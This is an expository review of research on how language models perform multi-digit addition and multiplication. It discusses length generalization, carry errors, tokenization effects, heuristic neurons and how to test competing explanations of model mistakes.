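Dai and Fan tested 77 models with written reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. A model can number the items as it reasons, but Dai and Fan argue that it can't match the numbers to the items because the items are identical. Two models also made mistakes after a few hundred items when asked simply to copy the string. Reasoning helped 12 of 13 models when the task was to track four objects through a series of swaps, where the model can write down each object's location by name. It typically extended the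 length they could handle 4.6-fold.

Failure on long strings of identical items therefore comes partly from losing track of position. It may not carry over to sums, where each column has a different position and usually different digits. The result shows that a sudden collapse in accuracy can have causes other than slips, but we can't tell from the suddenness alone whether rules or memory ran out.

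### A collapse just beyond the training lengths

The length at which accuracy falls can be more informative than how steeply it falls. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) trained several existing models further on 50,000 additions with numbers up to a fixed length, then tested them on longer numbers. The table shows how often four of the models got the whole sum right.

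| Model | Longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

(Two older models, GPT-2 small and OPT-125M, got only 30% and 36% right within the trained lengths and nothing right beyond them.)

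Independent slips can't explain such a steep fall in accuracy. If Lucie-7B made them at a rate that gave 98.6% accuracy on numbers of up to 30 digits, it would still get about 97% right at 31 or 32 digits. In each model, the fall comes just past the longest numbers in training, at seven digits in one and 31 in the other. A method that covers only the trained lengths would produce this pattern. Accumulating noise could also produce a steep fall, but it wouldn't explain why the fall comes at those lengths.

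A model that fails on longer numbers may still have a general rule for carrying. To add the right digits, it has to work out which ones share a column, and its training included no examples with a 31st digit. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both how well a model represents the number and how well it applies the procedure to it.

Two attempts to prevent the collapse in Qwen3-0.6B show that the way numbers are represented accounts for a good part of it. The first added explicit information about each number's value, along with extra training signals about its digits and carries. The second, modeled on a technique called Abacus, gave the model each digit's place within its number but no information about how to carry.

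| Version of Qwen3-0.6B | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With number information | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| With digit places | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Knowing the digits' places was enough to raise the model's accuracy from zero to 34.2% on numbers three or four digits longer than any in training. The model must therefore have learned something about adding columns that it could apply to longer numbers once it could find the columns. But its accuracy fell by more than half between 22 and 24 digits, so knowing the places did not give it a reliable procedure.

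For the small models, Barman and colleagues tried a component that reads and writes numbers column by column. With it, GPT-2 small reached 99.5% accuracy within the trained lengths, 58.3% on numbers one or two digits longer, and 1.4% beyond that. The researchers tested two other remedies on a different task, judging whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. Stating the scanning rule in the prompt helped a large Llama model on short and medium sequences. Training small networks to write out each intermediate result extended the lengths they could handle, but accuracy still collapsed on longer sequences with either remedy.

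Barman and colleagues also gave models an explicit addition rule in the prompt, without training them on it. The models had to add the last digit of each number and the carry, record the result, remove those digits and repeat, writing out every intermediate state. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit ones. If independent slips explained the 90%, the formula would predict 0.9⁷, or 48%, for sums seven times as long. Based on those two scores alone, Qwen3-32B could be following the rule and occasionally slipping.

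The model's written steps show that it was not following the rule. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct steps. Over all the lengths tested, it removed the last digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time but got the new carry right only 49.4% of the time, about the same as if it had always written the same carry. Its answer matched the result of its own final step in only 28 of 594 correct sums. The model must have found most of its correct answers some other way, so the decline in accuracy reflects that method, not the rule in the prompt.

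### Which procedures carry over to longer inputs

A general algorithm that is short for a person can be awkward for a transformer, the kind of network behind these models. One theory tries to make this precise with RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can readily do. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues conjectured in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2024) that a transformer trained on short inputs will tend to succeed on longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. If they are right, the network needs both a simple rule for addition and a simple way to carry it out with its own operations.

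Ordinary addition is awkward in this respect, because the model has to write digits before it reaches the carries and match up digits that are far apart in the text. Barman and colleagues supplied the digit places, which makes the matching easier but doesn't supply the carry, so the large improvement is what we would expect from the conjecture. This isn't a strict test, because many other theories would also predict that a model adds better when it can find the columns.

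It is unclear how far such aids can help models that are already trained. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey of how models handle numbers, Ni (2026) concludes that changes like Abacus work for models trained from scratch but often can't be applied to large pretrained ones. Barman and colleagues' result is a partial exception because Qwen3-0.6B was pretrained, but the model is very small and they trained it further only on arithmetic.

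The models in their main comparison differed in size and design as well as in the longest numbers they were trained on. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model with different maximum lengths, say 10, 20 and 30 digits, and the same number of examples. If the length at which accuracy collapsed rose with the maximum, noise in a fixed procedure could not be the main cause. If all the copies failed at about the same length, a limit on the model's accuracy or memory would be the better explanation.

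## Do wrong answers look like slips in a procedure?

A curve of accuracy against length doesn't show what the wrong answers were, and two models with similar scores can make very different errors. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small models 16,991 multiplications, from single digits up to three-digit numbers times four-digit ones. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8% right and Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4%. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the correct parity 69.5% of the time in the smaller model and 92.7% of the time in the larger one. A random wrong digit would have the correct parity 44.4% of the time.

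A carry that is off by one turns an even digit odd or an odd digit even, so it can't explain most of the larger model's wrong tens digits, which were still correctly odd or even. An ensemble with a good rule for odd and even and poorer rules for the exact digit would produce these errors. An imprecise internal code for numbers might too, and that is closer to what Bolton and colleagues suggest. In the two highest columns, the same model's errors were mostly off by one (64% and 85%), so it didn't fail the same way in every column. Wrong digits from Llama and Gemma models showed no such tendency to be correctly odd or even, but these models got under 30% of the problems right and may often have been guessing.

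Models can make different errors from people even after researchers bring their scores closer together. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models. When asked to repeat a list of digits, people managed 6.88 on average, while every model repeated lists of up to 20 perfectly. The models' scores on this test became more human when the researchers told them to act like people with limited memory, and also when the researchers instead let them keep only four short notes.

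The models' mistakes still differed from people's. Models told to act forgetful tended to repeat the whole list with one or two digits changed in the middle, and 87% of their wrong answers had the right length, compared with 55% of people's. Models with four notes often left off the end of the list. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71.2% of the time for people, 56.1% for the models acting forgetful and 94.1% for those with notes. The last figure may be high because losing or shortening a note would remove several digits at once. Since the models acting forgetful could repeat the list perfectly, their mistakes show how they imitate forgetting rather than how their memory fails.

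Researchers who study school mathematics have long used wrong answers to infer a pupil's method. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) separates a slip, which is an arithmetic or copying error in otherwise correct work, from a misconception. *MalruleLib* (2026) describes how Brown and Burton's BUGGY project of 1978 modeled pupils' errors as small changes to a correct procedure and used those models to predict the next mistake. A pupil who thinks 0.29 is more than 0.3 because 29 is more than 3 will probably also think 0.41 is more than 0.5, while a pupil who slipped will probably get the next question right.

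### Two common errors in long sums

The most detailed study of this kind on large models is *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026). For every length from 1 to 100 digits, the researchers drew 100 random pairs of numbers and asked each model to add each pair and write only the answer. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did far better, and failed only when it didn't use the code or miscopied the result.

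Most of the wrong answers fitted one of two descriptions. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. For example, the correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011. Shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so an answer that begins with 567900 counts as a misalignment. Bie and colleagues tried shifts of up to ten places and required the first six digits to match. A random answer would meet this test about 0.002% of the time.

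In a close-carry error, the model misses a carry from a column that totals 10 or adds one from a column that totals 9, counting any carry into that column. For example, the ones column totals 10 in 11 + 19 = 30, so an answer in the twenties has missed a close carry. It totals 9 in 10 + 19 = 29, so an answer in the thirties has an extra carry. The researchers checked only the first wrong digit from the left. If the numbers being added had random digits, a wrong digit chosen at random would count as a close-carry error only about 2% of the time.

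| Model | Errors that fit either description | Digits per token | Typical misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | One place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 | Three places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 | Three places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 | Less consistent in direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | One place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | One place |

(Bie and colleagues inferred the token sizes for the Claude and Gemini models from indirect evidence.)

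Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have similar totals, but most of Claude's errors were close carries, while most of Gemini's and GPT-5's were misalignments. Some models also produced runaway answers, at least 50% longer than the correct one and sometimes thousands of digits long.

Misalignments are good evidence against a method that relies on the rough size of the answer. The range rule in the invented ensemble would give no votes to an answer beginning with 567900 when the sum is 679011. At least six digits in a row are correct for the shifted numbers, so the model adds digit pairs correctly even after picking the wrong pairs. That looks like correct work after a slip, but an ensemble with a separate rule for each pair of digits would do the same if it received the wrong pairs.

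### How tokens affect the columns

GPT-5 was more accurate when a number's length was divisible by three, especially on longer numbers. Its tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left and puts any remaining one or two digits in a shorter token at the end. A 60-digit number therefore fills 20 equal tokens, while a 61-digit number ends in a one-digit token. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 showed a similar three-digit pattern in their misalignment errors, but the models that tokenize each digit separately did not.

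Accuracy that rises and falls with length therefore doesn't have to mean that a model switches methods. Uneven tokens probably don't explain the erratic results that Raju and Netrapalli found in Gemini 2.5 Pro, though, since that model appears to read single digits. They also can't be the main cause of misalignment errors, because the models with single-digit tokens made more of them overall.

In an older experiment, Singh and Strouse (2024, *Tokenization counts*) changed the tokens directly. They asked GPT-3.5 to add seven- to nine-digit numbers, with solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5's tokenizer splits 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, but splits 8,302,080 into 8, 302 and 080 with commas between them. With commas, the groups in the numbers and the answer line up from the right, as columns do in long addition, and accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about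 as well, so the gain didn't come from commas being familiar. Adding spaces to give the model more tokens to compute with didn't produce the same gain.

GPT-3.5 got 8.25% of sums right when the numbers were written without separators and the answer had more digits than either number. In almost all the others, it wrote the first three digits correctly and got the fourth wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference. Singh and Strouse took this rigid pattern as a sign of an underlying algorithm, because cognitive scientists often treat such patterns as evidence of systematic processing.

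The pattern shows that the errors were systematic, but heuristics also produce systematic errors. The invented ensemble, for example, gives 643 for 217 + 416 every time. The size of the errors also doesn't suggest a missed carry, which would make the fourth digit wrong by exactly one. GPT-3.5's fourth digits were off by various amounts, and off-by-one errors were only slightly more common than others.

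Apart from this pattern, almost all of GPT-3.5's errors were off by one, and nearly all of those were in the last digit of a token. That digit depends on a carry from a token the model hasn't written yet. If GPT-3.5 were adding column by column and slipping at random, the last digit of a token should be wrong no more often than the others.

### Missed carries or approximate ones?

More than half of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, too many for random forgetting to be a good explanation. These errors look like a person forgetting to carry in long addition, but a person can forget a carry whether the column totals 10 or 17. With random digits, about half of all columns produce a carry, and only about 19% of those total exactly 10, so only about 19% of randomly forgotten carries would be close. Similarly, about 19% of carries added by mistake would fall on a total of exactly 9.

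An approximate rule explains the concentration better. A model that writes from the left could estimate the sum of the digits to the right and round down to get the carry. In 241 + 360, the last two digits of each number make 41 + 60 = 101, or 1.01 hundreds, so the carry is 1. If the model estimated 0.99 instead, it would carry nothing. When two numbers are added and the column to the right totals 9 or 10, the true value is close to 1, so a small error in the estimate is most likely to change the carry.

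Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found errors of this kind in Qwen3-4B, which added three ten-digit numbers at a time. Off-by-one errors were common when the value to be carried was close to a whole number and rare when it was about halfway between two. If the model's estimate has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and δ is the fractional part of the true value, then

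P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

Here Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. One term covers a carry that is too low, and the other covers a carry that is too high. With the noise σ at about 0.05, the formula accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate. The estimated σ rose to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five.

This method applies one procedure to every column, unlike a typical heuristic ensemble, but it also differs from a noisy version of long addition. In long enough sums, the value to be carried can be arbitrarily close to a whole number, so an estimate with any fixed amount of noise will eventually fail.

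A procedure that works column by column could also produce close-carry errors if it sometimes misadded a column by one. In 241 + 360, taking 4 + 6 as 9 would lose the carry and put a 9 in that column, giving 591. Misjudging only the carry would give 501. The digit after the first mistake therefore helps tell these errors apart, although a model that has already written 5 might write 9 next because that brings the answer closer to the right total. An error of one also needn't involve a carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) notes that in a small multiplication network that arranges digits in a circle, a slight error in position would produce a neighboring digit.

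Bie and colleagues also tested whether close-carry errors occur independently. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many of these each model got right before its first error. If each close carry fails independently with probability p, the chance of i successes before the first error is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The results often nearly matched this formula, particularly for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry.

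Independent errors and an exponential decline in accuracy both fit slips, but they don't rule out an approximate rule, because random digits also scatter the combinations that such a rule gets wrong. Researchers could check by keeping the digits in a few columns around an error and replacing those far from it. A random slip would seldom recur in the same column, while a rule that depends on nearby digits would often fail there again.

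Changing the digits just to the right of a close carry would separate the explanations more directly. In both 241 + 360 and 244 + 365, the tens column totals 10 and receives no carry. Long addition takes the same step in each, so slips should be about equally common. An approximate carry would have a value of 1.01 in the first sum and 1.09 in the second. With σ at 0.05, the formula predicts a wrong leading digit 42% of the time in the first and 4% in the second. That σ comes from a small model adding three numbers, so the predicted gap matters more than the exact rates. The one-digit lookahead heuristic that Baeumel and colleagues describe would get both sums right, because 4 + 6 produces a carry whatever the units digits are.

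Another option is to have the model write the answer from right to left. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) includes this condition, with the input numbers written as usual. Each carry then comes from a column the model has already worked through. If close-carry errors mostly disappear, the model was probably guessing carries from columns it hadn't reached. If they persist, it has trouble with the carry even when it doesn't need to guess. The share of errors that are close carries is a better measure than accuracy, since writing backward is unfamiliar and may cause other mistakes. Hidden reasoning complicates the comparison, because a reasoning model such as GPT-5 could have worked from right to left before giving its answer in the usual order.

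### Errors in late 2026

Newer models make too few mistakes for the same analysis at these lengths. In October 2026, Mohsenvand gave ten language models 220 problems each, with 20 at every length (*Sketchpad*, 2026). The problems were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, and each response could use up to 32,768 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. These three models made all their errors on the 40 sums with 300 or 1,000 digits.

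GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete, well within the token limit and in the same form as its correct ones, so a user could not tell from their appearance that they were wrong. Five open-weight models got between 149 and 199 right, and they failed mostly by running out of tokens. Those failures don't show which digits the models would have got wrong.

Three, four and thirteen errors are too few to show whether close carries are still a weak point. Researchers could get more errors without using longer numbers by choosing sums in which most columns total 9 or 10. If accuracy were much lower on these than on other sums with the same length and number of carries, close carries would still be a problem for the newer models.

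## Do gaps in a set of heuristics predict which problems fail?

If researchers know which heuristics a model uses, they should be able to predict which problems it will get wrong. This is the strongest form of the claim that models rely on heuristics, and it holds for the invented ensemble. Anyone who knows the ensemble's range and last-digit rules can list the pairs of last digits it will get wrong before testing it on any sums. A noisy algorithm's errors can't be listed this way, because although problems with more steps are more likely to fail, which of two equally long problems fails is a matter of chance.

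Researchers first have to find the rules a real model uses. Nikankin and colleagues did this in detail for arithmetic, then ran a small test of whether the rules explain the failures.

### How a model gets from "226 − 68 =" to 158

The researchers worked mainly with Llama3-8B and repeated the main experiments on three other models. Each prompt had two numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operations and an equals sign. Llama3-8B stores every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

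They located the circuit by activation patching. They ran the model on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved the output of each component. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" and swapped in one saved output at a time. A component matters if the swap makes the correct answer, 158, less probable or the unrelated prompt's answer, 38, more probable. A few attention heads mattered, and they copied information about the numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign. There, the layers in the second half of the network built up the answer. These layers consist of thousands of units called neurons.

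To check that they had found the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every other component with its average over all arithmetic prompts. They then measured how strongly the model still favored the right answer.

faithfulness = (circuit only − everything averaged) / (whole model − everything averaged)

The result was 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so we can learn little from this figure about the model's failures.

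About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high. This comes to about 3,200 neurons across the 16 layers for each operation. Many responded to patterns a person can recognize.

| Type of heuristic | When the neuron responds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the answer lies in an interval | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | The answer is divisible by 8 |
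| Digit pattern | Certain digits stand in certain places | The tens digit of the answer is 6 |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same | In subtraction, the neuron favors 0 |
| Several results | The answer is one of a few values (division only) | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

For "226 − 68 =", the range neuron in the first row slightly raises the score of 158, and so do other neurons whose conditions the problem meets. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and often pass a feature to later layers instead of directly raising an answer's score.

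The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one heuristic. For a heuristic that covers n problems, they took the n problems that activated the neuron most and counted a match if at least 60% of them fit the heuristic. (For neurons that favor answers directly, they also considered how strongly the neuron favored the right one.) This threshold is stricter for some heuristics than for others. Only about a tenth of answers have a 6 in the tens place, so 60% is far above chance for that heuristic. But about half of all first numbers are even, so a neuron that ignored parity would score about 50% on that one. Even a real match can miss up to 40% of the problems that its heuristic covers.

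Two experiments tested whether the model needs the labeled neurons to answer correctly. In one, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type and gave the model 100 problems that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the problems that fit, and by less on the others. In the other experiment, they listed the heuristics that should apply to a given problem and switched off the neurons that best matched them. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. The damage also seems fairly specific to arithmetic, since *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites earlier findings that removing arithmetic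 neurons leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

These experiments are good evidence that the neurons cause the correct answers and that their labels help identify which neurons matter for which problem, but weaker evidence that the neurons form a loose collection of rules. A small exploratory analysis in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that some of the neurons may be parts of circuits that process numbers digit by digit.

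### Too few rules, or too little support?

Predicting which problems fail when someone removes neurons is different from predicting which fail in the intact model. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for Llama3-8B's ordinary mistakes. Either too few heuristics apply to the problem, or enough apply but they support the right answer too weakly. They sampled 50 problems the model got right and 50 it got wrong.

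On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right. Gaps in the set of heuristics therefore did not explain the failures, since gaps would have left fewer neurons that applied to the failed problems. The neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly higher on the problems the model got right, and Nikankin and colleagues conclude that weak support is the main reason for failure.

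There is very little evidence for that conclusion. With 50 problems in each group, the two averages would typically differ by about a fifth of a standard deviation by chance alone. The researchers call the advantage slight and report no significance test.

The problems the model got right and those it got wrong may also have differed in their mix of operations. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions right. Few multiplications qualified for the study, because most products exceed 1,000. If the researchers sampled at random from all the eligible problems, divisions would make up about 57% of the wrong answers but only 38% of the right ones. Neurons for division and addition may differ in number and strength for reasons unrelated to failure, so a cleaner comparison would use one operation at a time.

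It would also be better to measure the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer than its total support, because an answer wins only if it has more support than every other answer. In the invented ensemble, leaving familiar pairs aside, the right answers to 220 + 420 and 215 + 410 both get three votes. The right answer wins in the first problem, but in the second, the wrong answer 635 also gets three votes and ties with the correct 625.

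Finally, the researchers calculated the support from each neuron's actual activity on each problem. The neurons largely produce the model's answer, so adding up their contributions comes close to running the model again, rather than forecasting its answer from known rules. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) has the same limit. It predicted with over 90% accuracy whether a model would get a three-digit sum right, but its predictor uses the model's internal state during the sum, so it could work equally well whether the model uses heuristics or a noisy algorithm.

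The count of applicable heuristics did use the labels, and it did not predict which problems fail. But this is weak evidence against the strong hypothesis, because a label can cover many problems on which the neuron hardly responds, so the rules may have gaps that don't show up in the labels.

### A rule that looks one digit ahead

The one-digit lookahead heuristic of Baeumel and colleagues is a better test case because it is a single rule that a person can apply by hand. To find the carry into a digit, the rule adds up the column to its right twice, once with the smallest carry that could come into that column and once with the largest. If the two sums produce different carries, the rule picks one at random.

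carry = ⌊t / 10⌋ or ⌊(t + c) / 10⌋

Here t is the total of the next column, c is the largest possible carry into it, and the brackets mean rounding down. For 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the hundreds digits add up to 6 and the tens digits to 28. With four numbers, c is 3. The carry into the hundreds column is therefore 2 or 3, since 28 / 10 rounds down to 2 and (28 + 3) / 10 rounds down to 3. The rule gives a first digit of 8 or 9 with equal probability. The correct answer is 901.

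Baeumel and colleagues arrived at the rule by reading digits from the models' internal states, then made five sets of 100 sums to test it. The table shows how often three models got the hundreds digit right.

| Kind of sum | Example | Forecast | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Carry into the tens only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
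| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Tens total 9, carry comes in | 246 + 155 | 50% | 68% | 94% | 77% |
| Tens total 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 50% | 75% | 80% | 71% |

The rule predicts very well where the errors fall. The models made 135 errors on the 600 sums it marks as risky and 8 on the 900 it marks as safe. The last row is the most informative. The models got 20% to 29% of these sums wrong, although long addition should produce errors on a sum like 256 + 142 as rarely as on 231 + 124, since neither involves a carry.

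The rule is much worse at predicting how often the errors occur, and the table shows that it can't be exactly right. A model that ignored the units column would add a carry equally often in both kinds of risky sum. If it did so 60% of the time, it would get 60% of the sums that need a carry right and 40% of those that don't, so the two accuracies would total 100%. For these models they total 143%, 174% and 148%. The models must be getting some information from the units digits, as they would if they estimated the carry.

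The digits after a mistake also suggest that the models track the rough size of the answer. After wrongly starting 246 + 155 with a 3, a model tends to write 391 rather than 301, and 391 is closer to the correct answer, 401.

An intervention in Gemma-2-9B supports the idea that the next column supplies the carry. Baeumel and colleagues recorded the activity of neurons associated with the tens digit while the model computed 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry, and inserted it while the model computed 347 + 231. The probability of the correct first digit, 5, fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8.

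When more numbers are added together, more column totals are ambiguous, so the rule predicts lower accuracy. Baeumel and colleagues calculated this prediction by treating every possible column total as equally likely, which gives a total of 9 a 1 in 19 chance when two digits are added. With random digits, the chance is 1 in 10. Weighting the totals by their actual probabilities gives a simpler formula for sums of up to ten numbers.

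accuracy = 1 − (k − 1) / 20, where k is how many numbers the model adds

The next table compares both forecasts with results from the first version of Baeumel and colleagues' study, which used Mistral-7B and an older Gemma model. The table shows accuracy on the hundreds digit when the prompt contains no solved example.

| Numbers added | Original forecast | Corrected forecast | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
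|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 72.3% | 80.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 64.3% | 66.1% |

The forecasts get the trend right, but many other forecasts would too, since adding more numbers gives a noisy algorithm more chances to make an error. Baeumel and colleagues describe the rule as an upper bound on performance, but that holds only for a model that picks randomly between the possible carries. When the tens digits of four numbers add up to 7, for example, the higher carry is correct only if the units column carries a 3, which happens in about 2% of sums. A model that looked one digit ahead and always chose the likelier carry would get about 95% of the hundreds digits right with four numbers, rather than 85%.

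The pattern persisted in larger Llama models. Llama-3-70B writes three digits per token, so the researchers gave it six-digit numbers and checked the last digit of the first token. The model got that digit right 79% of the time when there was no carry, 67% when the carry came from the next column, and 48% when it came from two columns away. The rule explains the low accuracy on distant carries but not the 21% error rate on problems without a carry. Errors on close carries in newer and larger models suggest a related weakness.

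### Steps that appeared in training

An older approach predicts failures from the training data without identifying any rules. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) proposed that language models solve multi-step problems by matching pieces of the computation to pieces in their training data. It tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a task of choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum.

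They drew each calculation as a graph. For 7 × 49, the graph contains 7 × 9 = 63, the written 3 and carried 6, then 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. They then checked how often each step in a model's written work, together with everything leading up to it, had appeared in the training examples. On multiplication and the number-choosing task, these combinations had appeared in the training examples significantly more often when the model's final answer was right.

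Part of that difference follows from the method of counting. The researchers counted the steps the model wrote, including wrong ones. No correct training example could contain a step such as 7 × 9 = 61, so wrong answers would score lower however the model worked. Counting the steps of the correct calculation would avoid this problem, and researchers could do it before the model answered. Even then, easy steps such as multiplying by 1 might be both common in training and usually correct. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they can show only a correlation between what the model writes and the text before it.

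They also predicted which parts of an answer a model could get right by using a shortcut. Their measure is the fraction by which knowing some input digits X reduces the uncertainty about an output digit Y.

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product, so the gain is 1. The leading digits also give a lot of information about the product's leading digit. As predicted, models often got these digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong. A correct last digit is poor evidence for a shortcut, because long multiplication also produces it in a single step. A correct leading digit is somewhat better evidence because long multiplication produces it last, although many errors in the lower columns leave it unchanged.

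When the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications, it became almost perfect on the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, even with written steps. They suggested that transformers may be inherently limited on such tasks. At the time, GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time. In Mohsenvand's tests of October 2026, three leading models made no errors multiplying numbers with up to 20 digits.

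Later studies defined coverage precisely enough to calculate it before the test. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on a task with three input symbols. One random table turned the first two symbols into a hidden symbol, and another combined that hidden symbol with the third input symbol to give the answer. If two opening pairs gave the same answer whenever they appeared with the same third symbol, a network could treat the pairs as interchangeable and answer a new problem by swapping one for the other. Chang and colleagues counted the shared third symbols that supported such swaps for each test problem. The networks became accurate much sooner on problems with more support, and their accuracy on problems with little support lagged even after very long training.

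Accuracy on problems outside the coverage stayed at chance, about 1 in 50. No algorithm could have done better, because these problems needed entries of the random tables that never appeared in training, so the failures are weak evidence about the mechanism. The differences among covered problems are stronger evidence, since a network that had learned both tables would have answered all of them.

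Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found a similar effect with chains of operations on text, such as sorting letters and keeping only the vowels. The apparent success of small networks trained only on final outputs came mainly from new chains that did the same thing overall as one in training. Without such overlap, accuracy fell to near zero. A chain that did not appear in training may therefore still be covered, if it computes the same thing as one that did.

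### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, researchers must settle on the set of heuristics before seeing the model's errors, then use it to predict whether the model will solve each problem. Overall accuracy is a poor way to score these predictions because Llama3-8B solved about 95% of its problems, so always predicting success would be about 95% accurate.

A better score is the probability that the forecasts gave to the whole record of right and wrong answers, which can also be compared with a rival's. For the five sets of sums above, I assume the lookahead rule gives a 1% chance of error on safe sums and 50% on risky ones. The rival is a simple noisy algorithm that fails on every sum with the same probability, set to the model's overall error rate. If errors on different sums are independent, Mistral-7B's record is about 10¹¹ times as probable under the lookahead rule. But Gemma-2-9B's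 record is about 10¹⁸ times as probable under the constant error rate. Although 26 of its 27 errors fell on risky sums, the lookahead rule predicted far more errors than that. Researchers could correct this by estimating the error rate for risky sums from one half of the data and testing the forecasts on the other half.

The rival explanation, a noisy general algorithm, should be as strong as possible. Raju and Netrapalli's formula depends on a problem's length, and all these sums have three-digit numbers, so it would predict roughly the same accuracy for each set. A stronger noisy algorithm would also make errors more often when a carry passes through several columns, but it still couldn't explain the errors on sums like 256 + 142, which have no carries.

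The same method would work for larger sets of heuristics. Researchers could choose one operation, label the neurons using half of the problems, and record how much each label adds to every candidate answer. For the other half, they would add up these amounts without looking at the neurons' activity, then predict which problems fail and which wrong answers the model gives. The wrong answers would be especially useful because a noisy algorithm would rarely produce the same ones.

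An approximate carry is the hardest alternative to distinguish from the lookahead rule, since it also predicts errors when the tens digits total 9. As with close carries, changing the units digits would help tell them apart. The tens digits total 9 in both 251 + 141 and 256 + 143, so the lookahead rule predicts equal accuracy on the two sums. A model that estimates the carry should make more mistakes on the second, where the last two digits of each number add up to 99, because that is closer to 100 than the 92 in the first.

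## Does agreement between logically equivalent questions show a shared procedure?

Researchers can also test for a shared procedure without knowing any of a model's heuristics, by comparing its answers to logically equivalent questions. For example, a model with a single procedure for addition should give the same answer to 217 + 416 and 416 + 217. Similarly, a model should accept or reject both "all birds can fly" and its contrapositive, "anything that cannot fly is not a bird", and a model that can name Alice's husband, Bob, should be able to name Bob's wife. Researchers don't need an answer key, because when two equivalent questions get different answers, at least one is wrong.

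A fixed but faulty procedure should also make the same mistake on both forms of a question. A noisy algorithm often won't, because a random error on one form is unlikely to recur on the other.

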